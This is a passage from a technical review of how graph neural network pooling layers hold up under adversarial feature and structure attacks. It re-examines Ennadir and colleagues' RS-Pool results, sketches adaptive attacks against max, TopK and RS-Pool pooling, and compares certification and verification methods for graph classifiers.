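| ENZYMES | 20.4 | 27.5 | 46.3 |
| ER_MD | 11.4 | 16.2 | 29.2 |
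| MSRC_9 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 18.4 |

On five of these six datasets, RS-Pool takes roughly two to three times as long as sum pooling. On DD it takes only 9% longer, because message passing on DD's large graphs takes most of the time.

Ennadir and colleagues give the number of operations as proportional to $Knd$, for $K$ iterations on $n$ nodes with embeddings of length $d$. Their pseudocode needs more because it first computes $H^\top H$, which takes about $nd^2$ multiplications, or about 40,000 for 39 nodes and $d=32$. Multiplying by $H$ and then by $H^\top$ in each iteration would give the same vector with about 5,000 multiplications for $K=2$.

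More iterations bring little benefit on PROTEINS. Going from 2 to 10 iterations raises training time from 149 to 351 seconds but lowers the attack success rate by only 1.4 points. Clean accuracy is about one point lower, well within the variation between runs.

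## Accuracy under feature attack when only the pooling changes

Ennadir and colleagues compared RS-Pool with seven other pooling methods by training networks that differed only in the pooling layer and then attacking them. The results of their feature attacks are the most direct evidence on whether pooling makes such attacks easier or harder.

### One network, eight pooling layers

Every network has two GCN layers with node embeddings of length 32, followed by the pooling layer and a small fully connected head. All networks share the same initialization and training. The eight pooling methods are sum, mean, max, SAGPool, TopK, PANPool, SortPool and RS-Pool, which uses the dominant direction of the node embeddings.

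The networks still differ in a few other ways. SAGPool, TopK and PANPool return a smaller graph, so the network must combine the remaining nodes with a sum, mean or maximum. SortPool gives the head several rows instead of one vector, so the head needs more weights. Ennadir and colleagues don't say how they combined the remaining nodes or how many nodes these four methods keep.

The table gives accuracy in percent, first on clean graphs and then under the gradient attack on features, which the paper calls PGD. The number after ± is the standard deviation of the attacked accuracy across runs. Accuracy is presumably measured over all test graphs, including those that the network misclassified before the attack.

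| Pooling | PROTEINS | DD | NCI1 | ER_MD | MSRC_9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 74.2 / 68.4 ± 4.0 | 75.1 / 36.9 ± 3.6 | 70.6 / 38.6 ± 2.8 | 64.0 / 41.9 ± 3.2 | 88.6 / 84.8 ± 2.8 |
| Mean | 70.8 / 64.6 ± 2.2 | 70.1 / 36.9 ± 6.8 | 67.9 / 36.4 ± 3.5 | 61.1 / 45.3 ± 1.4 | 88.6 / 85.6 ± 4.0 |
| Max | 73.2 / 66.4 ± 4.1 | 74.1 / 46.4 ± 6.4 | 68.2 / 37.9 ± 5.3 | 61.4 / 45.3 ± 4.6 | 88.6 / 85.6 ± 2.8 |
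| SAGPool | 72.3 / 64.3 ± 3.6 | 71.3 / 49.9 ± 1.8 | 70.4 / 36.6 ± 2.2 | 61.1 / 45.7 ± 3.5 | 90.1 / 87.1 ± 1.1 |
| TopK | 73.2 / 64.9 ± 6.9 | 74.4 / 28.7 ± 3.7 | 70.9 / 35.1 ± 2.2 | 66.3 / 45.3 ± 3.8 | 87.1 / 83.3 ± 1.1 |
| PANPool | 74.7 / 68.8 ± 2.9 | 75.7 / 37.5 ± 4.1 | 70.4 / 38.4 ± 1.8 | 69.7 / 45.3 ± 2.1 | 89.4 / 85.6 ± 3.9 |
| SortPool | 72.3 / 66.7 ± 2.9 | 74.9 / 47.9 ± 4.8 | 69.5 / 36.2 ± 3.6 | 67.1 / 43.1 ± 3.5 | 89.4 / 84.1 ± 1.9 |
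| RS-Pool | 73.5 / 69.9 ± 4.1 | 74.6 / 51.8 ± 1.1 | 70.1 / 39.4 ± 1.9 | 65.9 / 55.1 ± 4.9 | 89.7 / 88.3 ± 1.1 |

DD provides the clearest evidence that pooling matters. Clean accuracy on DD varies by less than 6 points across methods, but attacked accuracy ranges from 28.7% with TopK to 51.8% with RS-Pool, a gap far too wide to be random variation. On PROTEINS, NCI1 and MSRC_9, the attacked accuracies lie within 6 points of each other, and many of the standard deviations are 3 points or more. On ER_MD, seven of the methods lie within 4 points of each other, and only RS-Pool falls outside that range.

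The small differences on clean graphs are typical. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) reviews earlier benchmarks and finds that no pooling method is consistently most accurate and that networks without hierarchical pooling match most of those with it. Replacing learned clusters with random ones also barely changes accuracy. Since clean accuracy gives little reason to prefer one pooling method over another, even a moderate difference in robustness could be a reasonable basis for choosing.

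Whether a pooling method drops nodes doesn't predict its accuracy under attack. SAGPool and TopK both keep only the highest-scoring nodes, but their accuracies under attack on DD differ by 21 points, more than twice the largest gap among sum, mean and max. TopK has the lowest accuracy under attack on DD, NCI1 and MSRC_9, while SAGPool has the second highest on DD and MSRC_9.

### Sum, mean and max

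Under PGD, mean pooling is more accurate than sum pooling on ER_MD and MSRC_9, equally accurate on DD, and less accurate on PROTEINS and NCI1. However, it also has lower clean accuracy on every dataset except MSRC_9, where the two are equal. In points of accuracy lost, mean pooling does better on four of the five datasets:

| | PROTEINS | DD | NCI1 | ER_MD | MSRC_9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5.8 | 38.2 | 32.0 | 22.1 | 3.8 |
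| Mean | 6.2 | 33.2 | 31.5 | 15.8 | 3.0 |
| Max | 6.8 | 27.7 | 30.3 | 16.1 | 3.0 |

If we instead measure the share of clean accuracy lost, mean pooling does better on only three datasets, because on NCI1 it loses 46.4% and sum pooling loses 45.3%. Attacked accuracy is the main concern when choosing a network to deploy. The loss is a more direct measure of pooling's effect, but it favours networks that make more mistakes on clean graphs, since they have fewer correct predictions to lose. The gaps are large enough for the choice between sum and mean pooling to matter much only on DD and ER_MD, and mean pooling loses less on both.

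Ennadir and colleagues predict from their bounds that max pooling can be particularly vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, which find the most influential nodes, but may outperform sum and mean pooling when an attack is spread more evenly over the nodes. Their results for feature attacks give little support to either prediction. Under PGD, a gradient-based attack, max pooling loses fewer points of accuracy than both sum and mean pooling on DD and NCI1. Under random noise, which should affect all nodes about equally, its accuracy is between those of sum and mean pooling on all five datasets.

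### How much RS-Pool leads by

RS-Pool has the highest accuracy under PGD on every dataset. It also loses the fewest accuracy points on three of them, but SAGPool loses slightly fewer on DD (21.4 compared with 22.8) and max pooling loses slightly fewer on NCI1 (30.3 compared with 30.7).

Its lead in attacked accuracy is small except on ER_MD. The table below compares each lead with its standard error, the typical size of the random error in the lead. We should take a lead seriously only if it is at least about twice its standard error.

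| Dataset | Runner-up | Lead | Standard error with ten runs | Standard error with three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | PANPool | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| DD | SAGPool | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| NCI1 | Sum | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| ER_MD | SAGPool | 9.4 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| MSRC_9 | SAGPool | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The last column is there because some of the results look like averages of three runs, although Ennadir and colleagues report ten. A fifth of MSRC_9 is 44 graphs, so three runs on a test set of that size make 132 predictions, and the average accuracy must be a multiple of 1/132, such as 83.3% or 84.1%. All 21 figures for the other seven methods on MSRC_9 (clean, PGD and noise) are within 0.06 points of such a multiple, but only about one in seven would be by chance. On ER_MD, all 24 figures, including RS-Pool's, fit three runs on 89 graphs, which is also a fifth of the dataset. RS-Pool's figures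 on MSRC_9 don't fit the pattern, so it may have had a different number of runs there.

The leads on DD, ER_MD and MSRC_9 would be convincing with ten runs, but with three, only the ER_MD lead exceeds twice its standard error, and even that would be borderline. These standard errors treat the runs of different methods as independent, so the leads could be more reliable if every method used the same test graphs. RS-Pool's advantage over sum pooling, the usual default, is clearer, at 14.9 points on DD and 13.2 on ER_MD.

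RS-Pool comes first on all five datasets, which is unlikely to be luck alone. If all eight methods were equally robust, the chance of any given one doing this would be about 1 in 33,000.

Tuning RS-Pool's scale factor for each dataset, as described earlier, could explain some of its lead. Ennadir and colleagues don't say how many values they tried or which graphs they used to choose among them. Suppose they tried five equally good values and kept the one with the highest accuracy under attack on the test graphs. On PROTEINS, that selection would raise RS-Pool's reported accuracy by about 1.6 points with ten runs, or 3.4 with three, and its lead there is only 1.1 points.

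RS-Pool's one large lead, on ER_MD, is also hard to attribute to the dominant direction. The graphs in ER_MD seem to be nearly complete, so mean and max pooling should behave alike there, as explained earlier, and both have an attacked accuracy of 45.3%. RS-Pool should also be close to mean pooling on these graphs, apart from a factor of $\sqrt n/\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of atoms and $\alpha$ is the tuned constant, but it reaches 55.1%. The extra 9.8 points probably come from the scale, the tuning or random variation in training. Training a network that multiplies the mean by $\sqrt n/\alpha$, with $\alpha$ tuned in the same way, would test this.

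### Gradients compared with random noise

The attack with random noise suggests another reason for caution. For DD and ER_MD, this table gives the accuracy under noise and the further points lost when PGD replaces it:

| Pooling | DD, noise | DD, further loss under PGD | ER_MD, noise | ER_MD, further loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 49.0 | 12.1 | 54.3 | 12.4 |
| Mean | 44.0 | 7.1 | 50.2 | 4.9 |
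| Max | 45.7 | −0.7 | 52.1 | 6.8 |
| SAGPool | 54.1 | 4.2 | 53.9 | 8.2 |
| TopK | 40.9 | 12.2 | 52.1 | 6.8 |
| PANPool | 51.0 | 13.5 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| SortPool | 49.7 | 1.8 | 53.6 | 10.5 |
| RS-Pool | 54.9 | 3.1 | 56.2 | 1.1 |

On DD, RS-Pool, SAGPool, SortPool and max pooling have the highest accuracy under PGD. They are also the four methods for which PGD lowers accuracy the least compared with noise. Max pooling, for example, ranks fourth under PGD but sixth under noise. These methods may resist well-chosen changes, or the gradient may be a poor guide to attacking them. The second explanation is plausible for max pooling, whose gradient reaches only the nodes that hold a maximum, and for SortPool, whose gradient ignores possible changes in the order of the nodes.

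For max pooling on DD, PGD does slightly less damage than noise. The difference is well within the random variation, but a good gradient attack with the same budget should do clearly more damage. Similarly, a gradient attack on the edges of NCI1 graphs lowers the accuracy of max pooling to 19.7%, while a search through random edge changes lowers it to 9.6%. So at least for max pooling, these gradient attacks can be far from the worst case.

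The same doubt applies to RS-Pool's large lead on ER_MD, which shrinks from 9.4 points under PGD to 1.9 under noise. Under noise, RS-Pool has the highest accuracy on four of the five datasets and trails SAGPool by 0.1 points on MSRC_9. It therefore seems at least as robust to noise as the other methods, though it leads by at most 1.9 points. Ennadir and colleagues describe no attack designed for RS-Pool, so part of its lead under PGD could come from the attack being poorly suited to it.

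### The same pooling layers under structural attack

Changing edges lowers accuracy much more than changing features in these experiments. On PROTEINS, the gradient attack on structure lowers the accuracy of max pooling to 28.2%, compared with 66.4% under the feature attack. This doesn't show that max pooling is inherently more vulnerable to changed edges, because the structural attack can change up to 30% of the edges, or about 22 in an average PROTEINS graph, and there is no way to determine what size of feature change would be equivalent.

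We can still compare the rankings. RS-Pool comes first under both PGD attacks, but the other rankings differ a lot. On PROTEINS, TopK comes second under the structural attack and sixth under the feature attack, and PANPool does the reverse. So a designer who picked a pooling layer based on structural attacks could end up with one that does relatively badly against feature attacks.

The ranking also depends on the layers before pooling. Ennadir and colleagues repeated the gradient attack with a GIN in place of the GCN. For PROTEINS, the attacked accuracies in percent are:

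| Message passing | Sum | Mean | Max | RS-Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45.8 | 34.2 | 28.2 | 51.9 |
| GIN | 22.6 | 26.2 | 41.3 | 43.1 |
| R-GCN | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.8 | 67.3 |

Of the three standard pooling methods, sum pooling has the highest accuracy under attack with a GCN and the lowest with a GIN. Replacing the GCN with R-GCN, a defence that makes message passing more stable, raises sum pooling's accuracy under attack by about 20 points. Keeping the GCN and replacing sum pooling with RS-Pool raises it by only 6 points.

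The results with a GIN, R-GCN and the other added defences all appear to concern structural attacks, because Ennadir and colleagues give the GIN attack the structural budget of 0.3 and mention no feature attack in either set of experiments. A further experiment flips bits in the network's stored weights and leaves the input graph unchanged. RS-Pool comes first on all four datasets in that experiment, by 0.1 to 4.7 points. The feature results therefore come from a single type of network, and it is unknown whether the rankings would hold with a GIN.

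### The missing feature budget

Ennadir and colleagues give neither the norm nor the size of the feature budget. The budget also seems to differ in kind from the one in the 2024 paper on GCORN, which shares three authors with theirs and reports attacks on GCNs for three of the same datasets. In that paper, PGD lowered the GCN's accuracy by 17 points on PROTEINS, 14 on DD and 21 on NCI1. In the pooling experiments, it lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points on PROTEINS, 21 to 46 on DD and 30 to 36 on NCI1, depending on the pooling. Changing only the size of the budget would not make the attack weaker on PROTEINS and stronger on the other two.

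Part of the difference between datasets could come from the length of the feature vectors. A one-hot vector has three entries in PROTEINS but needs at least 20 in DD to represent the amino acids. If the attacker may change every entry by the same amount, a node's features can move at least 2.6 times as far in DD as in PROTEINS. DD also has about seven times as many nodes per graph. Limiting the total change to each graph would remove both effects and could also change which pooling method ranks first.

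The feature table covers only one attack strength, so it doesn't show whether the methods would rank the same under a larger budget. Accuracy on MSRC_9 falls by at most 5.3 points with any method, and a stronger attack might produce clearer differences between them. If the features were one-hot vectors, the accuracies would also be weak evidence about attacks that swap one category for another. The released code should show the budget and the features, but the paper's text alone isn't enough to reproduce the table.

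### Other comparisons and replications

As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent replication and no other published experiment that varies only the pooling under optimised feature attacks. The survey *Graph Pooling for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) had already noted that few studies examined the robustness of pooling, and it listed only one attack framework, the 2020 attack on hierarchical pooling.

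An earlier experiment did test pooling methods with noisy features. *Structure-Aware Hierarchical Graph Pooling using Information Bottleneck* (2021) introduces HIBPool, which merges nodes into communities found from the edges alone, so changing the features can't affect which nodes merge, unlike in DiffPool. The test added Gaussian noise to every feature, with a standard deviation of up to twice the average node's largest feature value (a noise ratio of 2). Each table cell gives accuracy in percent at noise ratios of 0, 0.5 and 2.

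| Method | NCI1 | DD | PROTEINS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPool | 62.3 / 49.5 / 35.1 | 67.0 / 47.0 / 45.8 | 68.2 / 50.8 / 36.4 |
| ASAPool | 71.5 / 51.5 / 48.2 | 76.9 / 66.8 / 61.3 | 74.2 / 57.4 / 44.3 |
| HIBPool | 83.5 / 81.5 / 79.4 | 83.1 / 82.5 / 80.5 | 82.9 / 81.4 / 81.1 |

HIBPool's advantage is very large, but pooling is only one of several differences between these networks. HIBPool also trains with an extra objective that discourages the network from keeping irrelevant information about its input, and it combines the nodes in each community using measures of their position in the graph.

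The PROTEINS results are also suspiciously stable. HIBPool's accuracy is 81.08%, with a standard deviation of zero, at noise ratios of 1, 1.5 and 2. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every entry of a one-hot vector leaves little information about the category, so the network may be classifying these proteins almost entirely from their edges. That would make it robust to feature attacks only because it doesn't use the features, and such a network would fail on any task that depends on them.

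*Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale* (2026), another recent comparison of pooling methods, uses "robustness" in nearly the opposite sense. It tests whether networks can distinguish very similar graphs when a small structural difference changes the right answer. Many pooling methods score only about 0.5 on this test. A network that ignored every small change would do badly on it but very well under a feature attack, so neither score can be used as a substitute for the other.

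Repeating the experiment of Ennadir and colleagues should now take less work. *Torch Geometric Pool* (Abate and colleagues, 2025) presents a library with 20 hierarchical pooling methods and separate readout modules. A replication could use the same readout after every hierarchical method, which would fix one of the choices that the original paper leaves unspecified. It could also use ENZYMES with its 18 continuous features, so that small changes to the features would produce valid inputs.

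## Adaptive attacks and certificates as tests of a pooling layer

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a network's accuracy against the best possible attack, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular pooling layer, can reduce that bound. Certificates give a lower bound, because each one proves that no allowed change to the input alters a prediction.

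### How a pooling layer can make an attack fail

Sum and mean pooling pass a gradient to every node, so PGD works well against them. With other pooling layers, the gradient can be a poor guide to which changes are harmful, a problem called gradient masking. Running the same PGD attack on every layer therefore tests sum and mean pooling harder than the rest.

Max pooling's gradient, which reaches only the top node, can miss an easy attack. Suppose five nodes have one-dimensional embeddings of 1.00, 0.98, 0.97, 0.20 and 0.10, the class changes when the maximum falls below 0.85, and the attacker may lower each embedding by up to 0.2. Lowering the first three nodes succeeds easily. But a single gradient step lowers only the first node, and the maximum becomes 0.98. PGD with steps of 0.05 moves the top three nodes in turn and needs ten steps. With 50 nodes between 0.97 and 1.00, it would need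 at least 150. (A real network has many coordinates, which usually have different top nodes, so the problem is milder.)

The remedy is to compute the gradient on a smooth substitute,

$$\widetilde{\max}_u\,h_u=T\ln\sum_u e^{h_u/T}.$$

At $T=0.1$, the top three nodes receive 39%, 32% and 29% of the gradient. One step that moves each node as far as its budget allows lowers all three, and the true maximum drops to 0.80. A smaller $T$ matches the true maximum more closely but concentrates the gradient again, so the attacker can start with a large $T$ and reduce it. The attacker uses the substitute only to find the change, then tests that change on the original network.

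The ordinary gradient through TopK or SAGPool doesn't account for the effect of swapping a kept node for a dropped one. In the earlier TopK example on ethanol, the oxygen's score is only 0.007 above the end carbon's. An attacker wants to raise the first coordinate of $h_G$ relative to the second, and may change only the oxygen's features, by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.02. Following the gradient raises the difference between the coordinates from 0.17 to 0.19. Lowering both of the oxygen's features by about 0.014 makes TopK drop the oxygen, which raises the difference to 0.82. The gradient step doesn't cause this swap because it raises one feature and lowers the other, leaving the oxygen's score almost unchanged.

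A loss on the scores finds the swap in one step. The attacker maximises

$$y_{\text{first dropped}}-y_{\text{last kept}}$$

until the two nodes trade places, and then continues with the classification loss. Not every swap helps, so the attacker should try several pairs with close scores and keep the most harmful result. A smooth substitute also works here. It gives every node a weight between 0 and 1 that rises steeply around the cut-off, so that dropped nodes receive a gradient too.

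SortPool needs similar treatment. The attack can use a loss on the gap between two rows' sorting values, or it can replace the sort with a soft sort, in which each output row is a weighted average of all the rows. Restarts also help, because different starting points within the budget can produce different orders. If PGD succeeds from 10% of starting points, at least one of 20 independent starts will succeed 88% of the time. Restarts help much less if only a tiny fraction of the perturbations within the budget produce the harmful order.

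RS-Pool is difficult to attack because its power iteration starts from a random vector. Two iterations reduce the resulting error to about 2% of its initial size on ethanol, but only to 66% when $\sigma_2/\sigma_1=0.9$, so a perturbation that works for one start may fail for another. The attacker can average the gradient over many starts and then test the resulting perturbation on new ones. Averaging over 25 starts cuts the random error in the gradient to a fifth. If the code doesn't fix the sign of the singular vector, the attacker must first flip vectors where needed so that they all point the same way, or their gradients may cancel.

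The attacker could also treat RS-Pool as the weighted sum of node embeddings described earlier, freeze the weights, take a gradient step and then recompute the weights. Ennadir and colleagues do not describe either kind of attack, so it is unclear how much of RS-Pool's lead would remain under such an attack.

For categorical features, trying every single switch bypasses gradient masking completely and works the same way for any pooling layer.

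### What adaptive attacks did to earlier defences

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive attacks on defences for node classification. It sorted 49 published defences into categories and attacked seven of them, choosing one from nearly every category before running any experiments. Most earlier evaluations had computed attacks on an ordinary GCN and transferred them to the defence. Attacks designed for each defence lowered a measure of robustness across attack budgets by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN.

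SVD-GCN, the defence closest to RS-Pool, did worst. It replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation built from the matrix's largest singular values and their vectors, which filters out many of the edges that a standard attack adds. Because gradients through this step are very unstable, Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the step in their attack with fixed weights that estimate how much of each added edge would survive the filter. SVD-GCN's accuracy on the citation network Cora ML then fell below 24% when the attack could change up to 2% of the edges. A first working version of this attack took about three days, compared with half an hour for an attack on Jaccard-GCN, which removes edges between dissimilar nodes.

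Their general recipe is to understand the defence, probe it with transferred and gradient-free attacks, run a gradient attack, replace whatever spoils the gradient, choose a better loss and tune the attack's settings. They recommend a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. They also tried each attack on the other models. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a model did more damage than any attack transferred from another.

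These experiments change edges, and only one of the seven defence papers had discussed changes to features. We therefore can't infer from the 40% drop how far the accuracies in the pooling comparison would fall. The drop happened because the old attacks ignored the defence, which could also be true of the attacks in that comparison. The 2024 attacks by Foth and colleagues use smooth substitutes against classifiers of whole graphs, but they don't change existing features either.

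### Carrying intervals through the network

The simplest certificate replaces every number in the computation with an interval that contains all the values it could take under attack. If each input $x_j$ lies between $\underline x_j$ and $\overline x_j$, the smallest possible value of a weighted sum with constant $b$ is

$$\underline z=\sum_{w_j\ge0}w_j\,\underline x_j+\sum_{w_j<0}w_j\,\overline x_j+b ,$$

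and exchanging the two ends gives the largest. ReLU applies to each end separately. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, point out that message passing needs no special treatment when only the features change. With the edges fixed, a message-passing step is just another layer of weighted sums.

Sum pooling adds the lower ends and the upper ends of the nodes' intervals, and mean pooling then divides both by $n$. Max pooling takes the largest lower end and the largest upper end. Suppose an attacker may change every entry of ethanol's feature matrix by up to 0.1, again treating the features as measurements. After one GCN layer without learned weights or ReLU, the intervals are:

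| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| End carbon | [0.82, 1.00] | [−0.09, 0.09] |
| Middle carbon | [0.63, 0.86] | [0.29, 0.52] |
| Oxygen | [0.32, 0.50] | [0.41, 0.59] |
| Sum | [1.76, 2.35] | [0.61, 1.20] |
| Mean | [0.59, 0.78] | [0.20, 0.40] |
| Max | [0.82, 1.00] | [0.41, 0.59] |

In the sum-pooling network from the PGD example, the margin was $(h_G)_1-(h_G)_2-0.35$. Its lowest possible value is now $1.76-1.20-0.35=0.21$, which is positive, so no change within the budget can alter the predicted class. The same calculation certifies the graph up to a change of 0.134 per entry.

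The certificate is exact in this example, but in deeper networks the intervals quickly become too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't account for how values depend on one another. Suppose two nodes have embeddings $x$ and $1-x$, with $x$ anywhere between 0 and 1. Their sum is always 1, but interval arithmetic gives $[0,2]$. Their mean is always 0.5, but its interval is $[0,1]$. Their maximum lies between 0.5 and 1, but its interval is also $[0,1]$. So a network may be robust even when the certificate fails.

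Interval bounds also suit some budgets better than others. In the earlier 39-node example, a cap of 0.1 on the total change let the sum move by at most 0.62. An interval calculation allows every node to change by the full 0.1, which gives a bound of 3.9. Under this budget, it would make sum pooling look much more fragile than it is, while its bound of 0.1 for max pooling would be exact.

### Certificates from random noise

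Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's layers. It builds a new classifier that adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. In the standard version, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019, the new classifier's prediction can't change as long as the total Euclidean change to the features is below

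$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $p$ is a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that the original network outputs its most common class under noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose $\sigma=0.25$ and the network classifies 950 of 1,000 noisy copies of a PROTEINS graph as "enzyme". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "enzyme" is at least 92.5%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.925)=1.44$, the certified radius is $0.25\times1.44=0.36$. An attacker could put all of this change into one node or move each of the graph's 39 nodes by 0.058. Even if the network had classified all 1,000 copies as "enzyme", the radius would have been only about 0.62, because 1,000 samples can't establish a probability above about 99.3% at that confidence level.

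Neither radius covers switching one category for another, which changes a one-hot matrix by 1.41. With $\sigma=1$, the same 950 votes would give a radius of 1.44, just enough for one switch, but noise that strong would hide most of the information in the features. For categorical data, a version by Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann (2020) replaces Gaussian noise with random flips of the entries.

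The method works with any pooling layer, including TopK, SortPool and RS-Pool with its random start. But the certificate applies to the new classifier that votes over noisy copies, not to the original network. The new classifier may also be less accurate on clean graphs, especially if the network wasn't trained on noisy features. Voting also smooths out abrupt jumps in the pooling layer, so a good certificate for smoothed TopK is weak evidence that TopK is robust on its own.

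### Formal verification

Formal verification gives a deterministic guarantee for the original network. *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2024) replaces intervals with polynomial zonotopes, sets that can represent shared sources of uncertainty. In the example above, $x$ becomes $0.5+0.5\alpha$ and $1-x$ becomes $0.5-0.5\alpha$, with the same unknown $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, so their sum is exactly 1.

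If only the features are uncertain, these sets pass through GCN layers and sum pooling without loss of precision. Only the nonlinear functions introduce approximation errors. Ladner and colleagues list sum, mean and max as pooling options but work out only the sum. Mean pooling would only require dividing by $n$, while max pooling would need a further approximation.

They tested the method on ENZYMES and PROTEINS, including the continuous features, with three message-passing steps and some uncertain edges. They allowed each normalised feature to change by only 0.001 because their networks weren't robust to larger changes. Within that limit, they verified almost all of the PROTEINS graphs they sampled and a smaller share of the ENZYMES graphs. They changed no features in the citation network Cora because its data are binary, so small changes would have no clear meaning.

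Exact verifiers can also settle cases that approximate methods leave undecided. They turn the network into a system of constraints and use a solver to search for an allowed input with a negative margin. If the solver finds one, that input is an attack, and if it proves that none exists, the graph is robust. ReLUs make the search hard because each one can be on or off, and in the networks that Hojny and colleagues tested, an average ENZYMES graph has about 1,050 of them. Interval bounds help by showing that many ReLUs can only be on or only be off, but the solver can still run out of time.

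Hojny and colleagues verify graph classifiers with sum pooling and note that mean pooling fits easily into their constraints. Their method allows feature changes, but their experiments change only edges. They also check each graph against only one wrong class. ENZYMES has six classes, so an attack could still change the prediction for a graph that passes to one of the four unchecked classes.

GNNev, the verifier from Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska's *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025), checks all wrong classes and lets a node combine its neighbours' vectors by sum, mean or max. But to classify a whole graph, it always sums the final node embeddings. The verifier begins with constraints for the last part of the network and adds earlier layers only if bounds on their outputs are not enough to prove robustness.

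Liu and colleagues tested feature changes on node classification for fraud detection. On Amazon data, letting the attacker set the length of a username from 1 to 10 changed the prediction for 29.1% of nodes. Changing a single feature could cause errors in up to 75.8% of the cases tested on Amazon and Yelp. They also mention a newer verifier, RobLight, which is faster but handles only changes to edges.

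| Method | Can certify feature changes | Pooling for whole graphs | Feature changes tested on whole graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | yes | sum | yes, up to 0.001 |
| Hojny and colleagues | yes | sum, with mean a simple addition | no, only edges |
| Liu and colleagues | yes | sum | no, only on nodes |
| Randomised smoothing | yes, for the smoothed classifier | any | depends on the study |

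None of these three verifiers covers TopK, SortPool, RS-Pool, or max pooling as the final step. Max pooling should be manageable to add to the exact verifiers, since the solver only has to choose which node holds the maximum of each coordinate. RS-Pool would be harder because power iteration multiplies uncertain numbers together and divides the resulting vector by its norm.

*Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a graph classifier with sum pooling behaves correctly on every graph, if the graphs may be arbitrarily large and their features and connections rich enough. The proof translates Post's correspondence problem, a string-matching puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general, into a question about graph networks. A verifier that always worked could therefore be used to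 solve the puzzle, which is impossible.

This result doesn't affect feature attacks on a given graph, because the number of nodes stays fixed. Sälzer and Lange note that it doesn't conflict with certificates for limited changes to one graph. They also show that verification is possible for node classification when the number of neighbours is limited. For pooling, this means in practice that a verifier can certify test graphs one at a time but can't give the same guarantee for every graph the network might receive.

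### How to compare pooling layers fairly

In a new comparison on ENZYMES, the experimenter should perturb the continuous features and either leave the categorical ones alone or allow only complete switches from one category to another. Every network should have the same message-passing layers, initial weights and tuning effort. If RS-Pool gets a tuned scale factor, so should sum, mean and max pooling.

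The networks should also have nearly equal clean accuracy. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned each defence and the ordinary GCN to be more robust without changing their clean accuracy. A pooling study could tune its networks the same way, using separate validation graphs. It could also report results on the test graphs that every network classifies correctly, alongside accuracy on all test graphs.

The attack budget should specify a norm, a size and a number of nodes, and the study should test several sizes. It should include one attack that changes every node slightly and another that changes a single node a lot, because the ranking can differ between them. The experimenter can make the two comparable by giving them the same total Euclidean change. In a graph with 36 nodes, for example, moving every node by 0.1 and moving one node by 0.6 both give a total change of 0.6.

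Each pooling layer needs its own adaptive attack, with similar computing time and the same number of restarts. The experimenter should also try every perturbation on all the other networks, and count a graph as broken for a network if any perturbation succeeds there. This makes it less likely that one layer looks better only because less work went into attacking it.

Certified accuracy should be reported alongside attacked accuracy. It is the share of test graphs that the network classifies correctly and provably still classifies correctly under any attack within a given budget. Both figures must refer to the same budget and the same classifier, so a certificate from randomised smoothing should be paired with an attack on the smoothed classifier. Comparing the two can also reveal mistakes. If an attack within the budget succeeds on a certified graph, either the code or the proof has an error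 or, with randomised smoothing, the certificate is one of the small fraction that the method allows to fail.

Suppose mean pooling had a certified accuracy of 45% and an attacked accuracy of 55%. Its accuracy under the best possible attack would be somewhere between the two. If max pooling's figures were 20% and 60%, we couldn't tell which layer was more robust, even though max pooling has the higher attacked accuracy. If a third layer had 58% and 63%, it would be more robust than mean pooling on these graphs and at this budget, whatever attacks anyone invents later. On networks small enough for an exact verifier to finish, each layer's two figures would be equal.
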